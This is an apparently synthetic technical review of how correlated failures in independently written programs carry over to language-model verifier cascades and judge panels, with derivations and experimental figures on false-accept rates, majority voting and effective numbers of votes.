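Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

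Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from the 28th program's. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of tests.

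If the 27 programs failed independently, then given their individual failure rates, two or more would fail the same test about 127 times in a million tests. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, while 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Programs written 3,000 miles apart still failed the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed all of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

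About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. In another case, programmers checking whether three points lie on a line remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Knight and Leveson attribute neither mistake to the specification.

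We can also calculate from the published counts how much each additional program would have helped. If X of the 27 programs fail a test, then k programs picked at random all fail it with probability C(X, k)/C(27, k). The same formula estimates mₖ from repeated verdicts, with verifier calls in place of programs. Averaging this probability over the million tests gives the following results.

| Programs picked | Tests per million that all of them fail | Same, if failures were independent | Chance that the last program fails when the others have |
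|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 13 | 0.49 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.0003 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.0000002 | 8.5% |

The second program cuts joint failures by a factor of 54, and the third and fourth cut them by a factor of about 12 each. If failures were independent, every program would cut them by a factor of about 1,400. The last column rises because, as in a cascade, inputs that make one program fail tend to be hard for the next.

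Redundancy still helped a great deal. On average, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 tests per million, a nineteenth of the rate for one program. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

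Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures were independent. Programs with the same fault may rarely fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but made two or more programs fail together on only eight tests. Conversely, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated. As for program quality, the average failure rate was 0.07% in Knight and Leveson's experiment, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment.

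The best evidence in the reply is a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and Kelly was on the team. The programs again did not fail independently, although a vote among three programs lowered the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. The critics could still be right that stricter methods reduce shared failures, but Knight and Leveson knew of no data that tested this. They claimed only that independence had failed for one particular problem and that engineers should not assume it when calculating the reliability of critical systems.

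Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. The number of trials required supports their argument. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a failure rate is below one in 10,000. For one in a billion, a common target in aviation, it would take 4.6 billion.

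### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if their authors never communicated. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that fail on x. Separate programmers in effect draw their programs independently from this population. On a given input, n programs therefore all fail with probability θ(x)ⁿ. Averaging over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, gives

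P(all n fail) = E[θⁿ]

For two programs, the definition of variance turns this into

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability of joint failure under independence. The second term is positive unless θ is constant, meaning that every input is equally hard, so independently developed programs fail independently only in that case.

E[θⁿ] is the moment formula in Han's 2026 cascade model, with inputs in place of wrong answers and θ in place of α. Eckhardt and Lee published it four decades earlier, and Han doesn't cite them. Eckhardt and Lee also found the error floor for majority voting that Aksu derives.

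They had no data on θ, so they tried invented distributions. In one, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the varying θ, getting below that rate took 17 programs.

The theorem is about averages over the programs that might have been written. Two particular programs can still fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, and they never fail together if they fail on entirely different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model includes no way to deliberately produce such a pair, because every program comes from the same population.

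### Checks of different kinds

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that come from different development methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. Suppose that programs from method A fail on input x with probability θ_A(x), and those from method B with probability θ_B(x). One program of each kind will both fail on x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

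P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, programs from the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which can't be negative.

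The formula also applies to two gates, with α_A and α_B as their false-accept rates on a given wrong answer. Suppose each gate misses 30% of wrong answers:

- If the errors are independent, both gates miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.
- If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063, and both miss 15.3%.
- If the covariance is −0.03, both miss 6%.

If reliability starts at 50% and there are no false rejections, the two gates together raise it to 91.7%, 86.7% and 94.3% respectively. Measuring each gate separately would not distinguish these cases.

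This supplies the treatment of unlike gates that Han's single-α model lacks. For two gates, the mean of α_A × α_B is all that is needed. Dividing it by the mean of α_A gives the share of gate A's surviving errors that gate B will accept:

E[α_B] + Cov(α_A, α_B) / E[α_A]

In the three cases above, this is 30%, 51% and 20%. If no gate rejects correct answers, the best gate to add next is the one that accepts the smallest share of the surviving errors, which may not be the one with the lowest overall false-accept rate.

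Repeating gates A and B many times leaves only the errors that both always accept. If each gate has a blind spot covering 10% of errors, reliability starting at 50% can rise to at most 90.9% when the blind spots coincide, 99.0% when they overlap only by chance (1% of errors), and 100% when they don't overlap.

With three or more gates, the covariances between pairs don't determine how many errors pass every gate. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of error. Gate A always accepts kinds 1 and 2, gate B accepts kinds 1 and 3, and each rejects the others. A third gate could accept kinds 1 and 4, or kinds 2 and 3. Either way, each gate accepts half the errors and every covariance is zero. But a quarter of the errors pass all three gates in the first design, and none do in the second. In general, the share of errors that pass all three gates is the mean of α_A × α_B × α_C, and estimating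 it requires all three gates' verdicts on the same answers.

### Measured covariances

Negative covariance is possible in theory but may not be realistic. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in data from an experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a program, which is a closer parallel to a verifier cascade. The data came from computer science students who examined two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code, and 36 tested how the programs behaved. The table gives the share of faults that each approach would miss.

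| Checks applied | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reading | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One round of testing | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two separate code readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two separate rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The covariance was +0.004 for the first program and −0.038 for the second. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the readers missed another. Combining the two methods worked better than repeating either one on both programs, even where the covariance was slightly positive.

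Eight faults per program are too few to estimate a covariance precisely. No student used both methods, so the figures for combined checks come from multiplying the two methods' miss rates for each fault. This assumes that the two checks are independent for any given fault.

The faults in a new program are unknown, but their general kinds may be familiar. Littlewood and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation after sorting the faults into two classes, by whether the code involved train routes. For the two programs together, the two-class calculation gave a miss rate of 18.8% for one check of each kind, close to the 18.9% calculated from individual faults. For two code readings, it gave 20.7% instead of 24.4%, because it ignored differences in difficulty within each class. A team could use such classes to estimate how well two unlike verifiers would work together, but would overestimate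 the benefit of repeating one of them.

When methods are equally good, it is best to spread the checks evenly among them. With three methods and five checks, for instance, two of A, two of B and one of C are better than three of A, one of B and one of C. This rule applies to systems that fail only if every check fails, such as a cascade, which lets an error through only if every check misses it. In majority votes, Littlewood and colleagues note, a mix of methods can do worse than a single method. The rule also fails if the methods differ much in quality. Two independent gates with a constant α of 0.2 let through 4% of errors, but replacing one with a gate whose average α is 0.5 raises this to 10%.

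### From redundant programs to verifiers

The formulas apply to language-model verifiers if the verdicts are independent once the answer is fixed. The experimental results apply less directly, because the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment each computed an output, whereas a gate judges an output that already exists. If two programs fail in different ways, comparing their outputs can reveal the error, but two gates that accept the same wrong answer give identical verdicts, so comparing the verdicts does not reveal it.

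Gates can also reject correct answers, which adds a second covariance. Both gates accept a correct answer with probability E[β_A] E[β_B] + Cov(β_A, β_B), so a positive covariance is desirable here. The ideal pair would make different mistakes on wrong answers and the same mistakes on correct ones. Suppose each gate accepts 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the gates' verdicts are independent on both correct and wrong answers, two gates accept 36% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones, so the odds of correctness rise fourfold. If the gates instead have different weaknesses, with covariances of −0.03 on wrong answers and −0.15 on correct ones, they accept 6% of wrong answers but only 21% of correct ones, and the odds rise by a factor of 3.5.

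In practice, verifiers are easier to measure than programs. Estimating θ for a single input would take many separately written programs, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could do it for a new project. A language model's α on a given answer can be estimated by calling the model repeatedly, and two different models can judge the same set of wrong answers at little cost.

The 1986 experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in verifiers, because its programs failed so rarely. A correlation of only about 0.018 between two programs' failures made joint failures 26 times as common as independence would predict. If two verifiers each accepted 30% of wrong answers, the same correlation would raise the share that both accept only from 9% to 9.4%.

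## Experiments: language models as repeated checkers

Language-model judges err far more often than the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, which failed on 0.07% of inputs. In Iyengar's data, about a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of the eight judges. With error rates like these, adding judges can make accepted answers less reliable, depending on how the system combines the verdicts.

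### When a majority vote lowers reliability

The answers come from a public collection in which Llama 3.1 70B answered each question 100 times. A "call" in Iyengar's analysis looks up the stored verdict of a randomly chosen judge, so nine calls use several judges, some more than once. An answer's α or β is the share of judges that accept it. An answer can pass a majority vote of nine calls with four rejections, whereas a cascade would stop at the first rejection.

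For a single question, let Tₖ be the probability that a majority of k calls accepts a correct answer, and Fₖ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. As with any gate, an acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by the ratio of the two, Tₖ/Fₖ. Reliability with k calls is therefore lower than with one call exactly when Tₖ/Fₖ is less than T₁/F₁, which rearranges to

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

When the vote accepts more wrong answers, it does harm only if their acceptance rate rises by a larger factor than that of correct answers.

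As k grows, the vote accepts nearly every answer that a single call accepts more than half the time, and rejects nearly all the others. In Iyengar's example, the generator is right 40% of the time, and α is 0.75 for 60% of its wrong answers and 0.05 for the rest. The table shows the reliability of accepted answers for two kinds of correct answer, with a nine-gate cascade for comparison.

| Correct answers | One call | Majority of nine | Majority of very many | Nine calls, all accepting |
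|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always pass, 10% never do | 56.1% | 51.3% | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| All pass 60% of the time | 46.0% | 46.1% | 52.6% | 13.0% |

Majority voting and unanimity change reliability in opposite directions here. When most correct answers always pass, voting cannot accept any more of them and lets in more of the convincing errors, while a cascade gradually removes those errors. When each call accepts only 60% of correct answers, a very large vote accepts all of them, while a nine-gate cascade rejects 99%.

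On MATH-500, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. Acceptance of wrong answers grew by the larger factor, so the condition for harm holds, and Λ fell from 1.84 to 1.79. Λ would have risen slightly, to 1.93, if the calls had been independent and all wrong answers had been equally easy to accept, and all correct answers too.

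The harm was tiny in practice. Nine calls lowered the reliability of accepted answers on 61% of the questions, but average reliability across questions stayed at about 72%. The share of questions the system answered correctly changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of candidate answers.

The same procedure helped on the science questions in GPQA. Nine calls multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 0.75 and that of correct answers by 1.07, so Λ rose by about 43%. Average reliability rose from 56.9% to 63.8%, and reliability improved on 86% of the questions. The share of questions the system answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

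Even on GPQA, always making nine judge calls was a poor use of the budget. Iyengar counted a judge call the same as a new answer, so each judge call left room for one fewer answer. Averaged over a range of budgets, always making nine calls fell short of the best allocation by 3.84 points on GPQA and 1.69 points on MATH-500. Always making one call fell short by 2.58 points on GPQA and 0.10 points on MATH-500.

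The MATH-500 figures also give rough bounds on how a cascade of the same judges would have performed. About a third of the wrong answers are accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and each of these has at least a 7.5% chance of passing nine random calls in a row. A nine-gate cascade would therefore accept at least 2.5% of all wrong answers, eleven times as many as if every wrong answer had the average α. It would accept at most about 34% of them, far fewer than the majority vote's 53.4%, but it might also reject up to 47% of the correct answers. Its Λ would lie between 1.5 and 37, too wide a range to tell whether nine unanimous calls would beat one.

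### Errors in a model's own reply

Some systems have no separate verifier and rely on the generator to notice its own mistakes as it writes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how well this works by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. Only the markers that show who is speaking differed between the two conditions.

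The benchmark has three sets of errors: 286 slips on trivial questions such as 1 + 1, 1,313 worked solutions to grade-school problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 mathematics solutions containing errors that language models made themselves. Tsui ran 14 open models without extended reasoning, including four Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models then reached the right answer.

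| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's own reply | In its own reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Inserted into grade-school solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Genuine errors in mathematics solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as the fraction by which a model's success rate at correcting errors drops when the same errors appear in its own reply instead of the user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, without any training. "But" and "However" also reduced it, though by less.

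The models evidently could have fixed many of the errors they left uncorrected. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, showed little or no gap. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, and turning the reasoning mode on instead raised it to 84.3%.

Tsui traces the gap to training data. In common instruction-following data sets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of course. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

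The 64.5% figure differs from a false-accept rate in two ways. The benchmark counts a success only if the model finds the right answer, whereas a gate only has to reject a wrong one. The model also continues a reply that already contains a mistake, rather than being asked for a verdict. A gate normally makes a new call with the candidate answer in the prompt, which is much closer to the condition that put the mistake in the user's message, where the same models did far better. The result is therefore a good reason to check answers in a separate call, but it is weak evidence of how many errors such a call would miss.

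The benchmark also contains no correct answers, so it cannot measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a correct one. A prompt that makes the model more suspicious of every answer lowers β as well as α.

### Stronger generators make more convincing errors

In a cascade with a separate verifier, α depends on the generator's capability. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied systems in which a cheap model answers every question and a verifier selects which answers to replace with a stronger model's. They varied the generator's size and used GPT-4o mini as the verifier throughout, giving it each problem and solution but not the reference answer.

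On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, α rose from 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.17) for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 (0.44 to 0.66) for one with 14 billion, an increase well beyond chance. The results for the three largest generators, up to 32 billion parameters, were too close to separate, and the rise seems to level off at those sizes.

Even with no false rejections, these rates limit Λ to about 8.3 for the smallest generator and 1.8 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger generator may still deliver better answers, because reliability also depends on how often the generator is right before checking. With no false rejections, a generator that is right 50% of the time with α = 0.12 reaches a reliability of 89.3%, while one that is right 95% of the time with α = 0.55 reaches 97.2%. The gate removes 88% of the weaker generator's errors but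 only 45% of the stronger one's.

A stronger generator also fails on different problems, mostly harder ones, and that alone could make its errors harder to catch. Rajput and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Zhou and colleagues largely did. They compared generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, took one wrong answer per problem from each, and still found the effect. On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B.

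Zhou and colleagues suggest a reason based on individual examples. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which gives the verifier something to flag. Strong generators tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution is well organised but the answer is wrong.

Weaker generators gain more from verification. On mathematics problems of low to moderate difficulty, verification by GPT-4o narrowed the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

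Iyengar found that the effect also occurs when the verifier is a fixed test suite for code, which shares no training with the generator and exercises no judgement. This confirmed an earlier result by Stroebl and colleagues. Iyengar used the original tests for HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 generators by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by false-accept rate (a rank correlation of 0.97).

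For verifiers that give scores, part of the problem is where the user sets the pass mark. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which score answers, to compare wrong MATH-500 answers from the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the 70B version's wrong answers more often than the 8B version's. When Iyengar instead set the pass mark for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about the number expected by chance.

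The larger generator's answers received higher scores, whether right or wrong. This raised both α and β at a fixed pass mark, so looking at α alone exaggerated the loss. Adjusting the pass mark requires labelled answers from each new generator, and it isn't possible for a test suite that only passes or fails a program. The comparison covers only two generators from one family, so it does not show that re-tuning would remove the much larger differences that Zhou and colleagues measured.

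### Stronger verifiers and their price

Improving the verifier, by contrast, lowers α. With a 7-billion-parameter generator on the harder problems in the MATH benchmark, Rajput and colleagues measured an α of 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for GPT-5 mini. The difference between the two stronger verifiers is within the margin of error because the generator made only about 78 mistakes for them to judge.

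GPT-4.1 sent 46% of the questions on to the stronger model, although only 39% of the answers were wrong. Out of every 100 answers, it rejected about 37 of the 39 wrong ones and about 9 of the 61 correct ones. Rajput and colleagues conclude that removing the blind spot cancels the savings that the cheap generator was supposed to provide. Their figures suggest a milder conclusion, because even a perfect verifier would have sent on 39 questions. Most of the cost came from the generator's errors, and only a small part from false rejections.

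GPT-4.1 did well as a gate, with an implied β of about 0.85 and a Λ of about 17, enough to raise reliability from 61% to 96% in one step. GPT-4o mini's α of 0.42 limits its Λ to at most 2.4. Even if its repeated verdicts were independent and it never rejected a correct answer, it would need at least four calls to match that improvement, and if its verdicts share errors, it might never match it.

A stronger verifier does not always help this much. Zhou and colleagues sorted problems by how often their 15 models solved them. On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's accuracy rose steadily with its ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the generator was strong, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved the final answers barely more than using the much smaller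 Qwen2.5-7B.

The two sets of results are compatible if a verifier's effectiveness depends on whether it could solve the problem itself. Rajput and colleagues say that their strong verifiers could solve most of the MATH problems. Almost none of the models that Zhou and colleagues used could solve their hard problems. If so, a verifier chosen to lower a high α should be able to solve the problems that the generator gets wrong, and its score on easier problems is a poor guide to whether it can.

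### An error estimate that misses the errors

An operator without reference answers may try to estimate a cascade's error rate with the verifier itself. Rajput and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter generator and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. In each round, they fine-tuned the generator on a stronger model's answers to the questions where the verifier had rejected the generator's attempt. They hoped the generator would need less help over time.

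The generator got worse. The true error rate of the system's delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds. The rate estimated using the verifier stayed near 3%, so the operator would have seen no sign of trouble.

The reason is the same one that makes rerunning a fixed test suite useless. The delivered answers were those the verifier had accepted, plus replacements from the stronger model. The experiment stored GPT-4o mini's verdict on each answer and reused it, so a second check could never reject an answer that had passed the first. The estimate could count as errors only the replacements that the verifier rejected, and every wrong answer that the verifier had accepted counted as correct.

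This was a single training run, and another might have gone differently. But the gap doesn't depend on the training. When Rajput and colleagues left the generator unchanged, about 13% of the delivered answers were still wrong. They recommend checking a small random sample of delivered answers against an independent source, the only one of their measurements that would have exposed the problem.

They also simulated two remedies for a verifier with a large blind spot, using an artificial classification task in which training did improve the generator. With one verifier, 25% of the delivered answers were still wrong at the end. Requiring four verifiers to accept each answer reduced this to 14%. Auditing a random 40% of answers and training on the errors found reduced it only to 22%, because most of the audited answers were ones the verifier could already judge. The four verifiers had independent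 blind spots by design, so the simulation doesn't show how much a cascade of four real language models would gain.

### Inserted errors and a generator's own

More recent verifiers can score almost perfectly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. With one error inserted in each paper, a verifier based on Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% of the errors in July 2026. The best models had found five in six in February, and the first reasoning models had found around 30% about a year before that.

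If a gate rejected every paper in which it found an error, 99% recall would correspond to an α of 0.01, far below the rates in the other experiments. Λ also depends on how often the verifier reports errors in sound papers. It would be 50 if the verifier did so for half of them and 1 if it did so for 99%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured how many reported errors were real for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% recall figure has no matching β.

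Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. This is a serious weakness in a tool for correcting papers, but less serious in a gate, where finding one error is enough to reject a paper. The verifiers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers a person still needed to check.

A larger concern is that inserted errors may not resemble those that a generator makes by itself. An inserted error changes part of a sound paper, so the rest of the paper may contradict it. But when a generator makes a mistake early on, it tends to build everything else around it, as Zhou and colleagues observed. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 errors that language models inserted into scientific papers, reports that one of the main difficulties was avoiding traces of editing that would make the errors trivial to find.

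Unlike inserted errors, a generator's own errors are also ones that it failed to detect while writing. A verifier with similar training may well miss them too.

Tsui's experiments give some idea of how large the difference can be. The table shows how often two small models reached the right answer after reading a wrong one in the user's message.

| Wrong answers in the user's message | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
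|---|---|---|
| Slips on trivial questions | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| Errors inserted into grade-school solutions | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Genuine errors by language models in mathematics solutions | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| The model's own errors on mathematics problems | 9.9% | 6.4% |

Both models corrected most of the inserted errors and very few of their own. The comparison is imperfect because the problems get harder further down the table, and a model's own errors come by definition from problems it has failed at least once. Leaving out the two sources of olympiad-level problems raised the correction rate in the bottom row only to about 12% for both models. As before, these are correction rates, and a verifier may reject an answer it can't correct.

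Evidence on real errors in scientific papers is older. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. None of the 2025 models tested found more than about 21% of them. That is well below the 99% on CRED, but the verifiers were a year older and the papers came from many scientific fields, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the kind of error. Testing the 2026 verifiers on the same 91 errors would help settle this, provided the retraction notices were not in their training data.

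## Experiments: panels of different language models

If one model keeps missing the same errors, an obvious remedy is to ask models from several companies. Most experiments on such panels count votes or pool the reviewers' complaints. Few require every model to accept, as a cascade does, so their results must be adapted before they apply to one.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Suppose n judges answer the same questions. Write 1 for each wrong vote and 0 for each right one, and suppose that every judge's errors have variance σ² and every pair of judges has error correlation γ. The share of wrong votes on a question is the average of n such numbers. Its variance adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of γσ² each, all divided by n², which gives

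Var(share of wrong votes) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)γ]

For m independent judges the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

This equals n if γ = 0 and 1 if γ = 1. For any γ above zero, it cannot exceed 1/γ, however many judges there are. If the correlation varies between pairs of judges, γ is the mean.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and adding similar judges without limit would raise the number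 to about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates, their majority vote was right on about 94%. On three other data sets, the panel scored 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points below its best member.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 90.9% of them and wrong on the other 29. Agreement among all nine was therefore only slightly more reliable than agreement between two independent judges of average accuracy, who would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, if their errors fell evenly on the two wrong labels.

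Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement without using the correct answers, lowered it to 70.7%. Across four data sets, neither method recovered more than 11% of the shortfall. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have recovered between a third and nearly half of the shortfall on three of the four data sets, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can do much. Finding the best judge requires labelled examples, as does weighting by accuracy.

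For a cascade, the effective number of votes can understate the benefit of adding gates. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and each gate accepts every correct answer (β = 1) and 30% of wrong ones (α = 0.3), with independent errors on each wrong answer. Because the gates make mistakes only on the wrong half, their errors have a correlation of 0.18 across all answers. Nine gates would therefore count as 3.7 votes, yet each one multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by 1/0.3, as the Odds Law predicts. A cascade's designer needs ρᵥ, which covers wrong answers only. In Kohli's data, the panel's errors were still correlated after the items were separated by correct label, and the panel was worth between 1.85 and 2.40 votes within each of the three labels.

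These numbers apply less directly to today's models, because the panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all had stronger successors by late 2026. The labels are also open to dispute. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which the annotators disagreed most, and for these the "correct" label may only be the most popular reading. If all nine models prefer the second most popular reading, all nine votes count as wrong. On the items that every judge missed, about half of the votes were for "contradiction", which could reflect a shared mistake or a stricter definition of contradiction.

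Disputed labels can't fully explain why the panel was worth so few votes. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, it was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed, it was worth 1.99.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same company (about 0.44) than between judges from different companies (0.39). The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each model family left seven judges worth 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

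Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they shared neither.

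This measure covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. It is relevant to verifiers that solve the problem themselves and accept an answer that matches their own. Suppose such a verifier is wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, α is 0.30. If they matched only a third of the time, as expected by chance, α would be 0.17.

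Mixing models helps when they are about equally good. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared three votes from different models of similar accuracy with three votes from the best single model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 in the mixed panel and 0.80 in the single-model panel, so the three votes were equivalent to 1.6 and 1.2 independent votes, respectively. The mixed panel was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. Chen also formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality. The majority vote in these trios was on average less accurate than the trio's best member, since two weak models can outvote a strong one.

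### Panels that review scientific papers

Reviewing a paper is closer to what a gate does than labelling sentences is. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews by up to eight models from different families with the human reviews on record for 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But the combined scores of eight models were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Together, the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

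That percentage is not a false-accept rate, because a gate needs to find only one serious fault to reject a paper. A second group of human reviewers would also have missed some of the first group's points. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) notes that the main measure of omissions does not credit the models for concerns that only they raised.

Discussion did not correct the shared errors. When the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. Nine models also took the role of the area chair, who recommends the final decision. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. The comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on them. Still, it shows how gates that read the same report can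 all miss what the report leaves out.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied choice of models, prompts that highlighted missed weaknesses and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. The scores matter because noise alone can lower a correlation. In Liu's experiment with repeated calls, a higher temperature made one model's errors much less correlated but each call less accurate.

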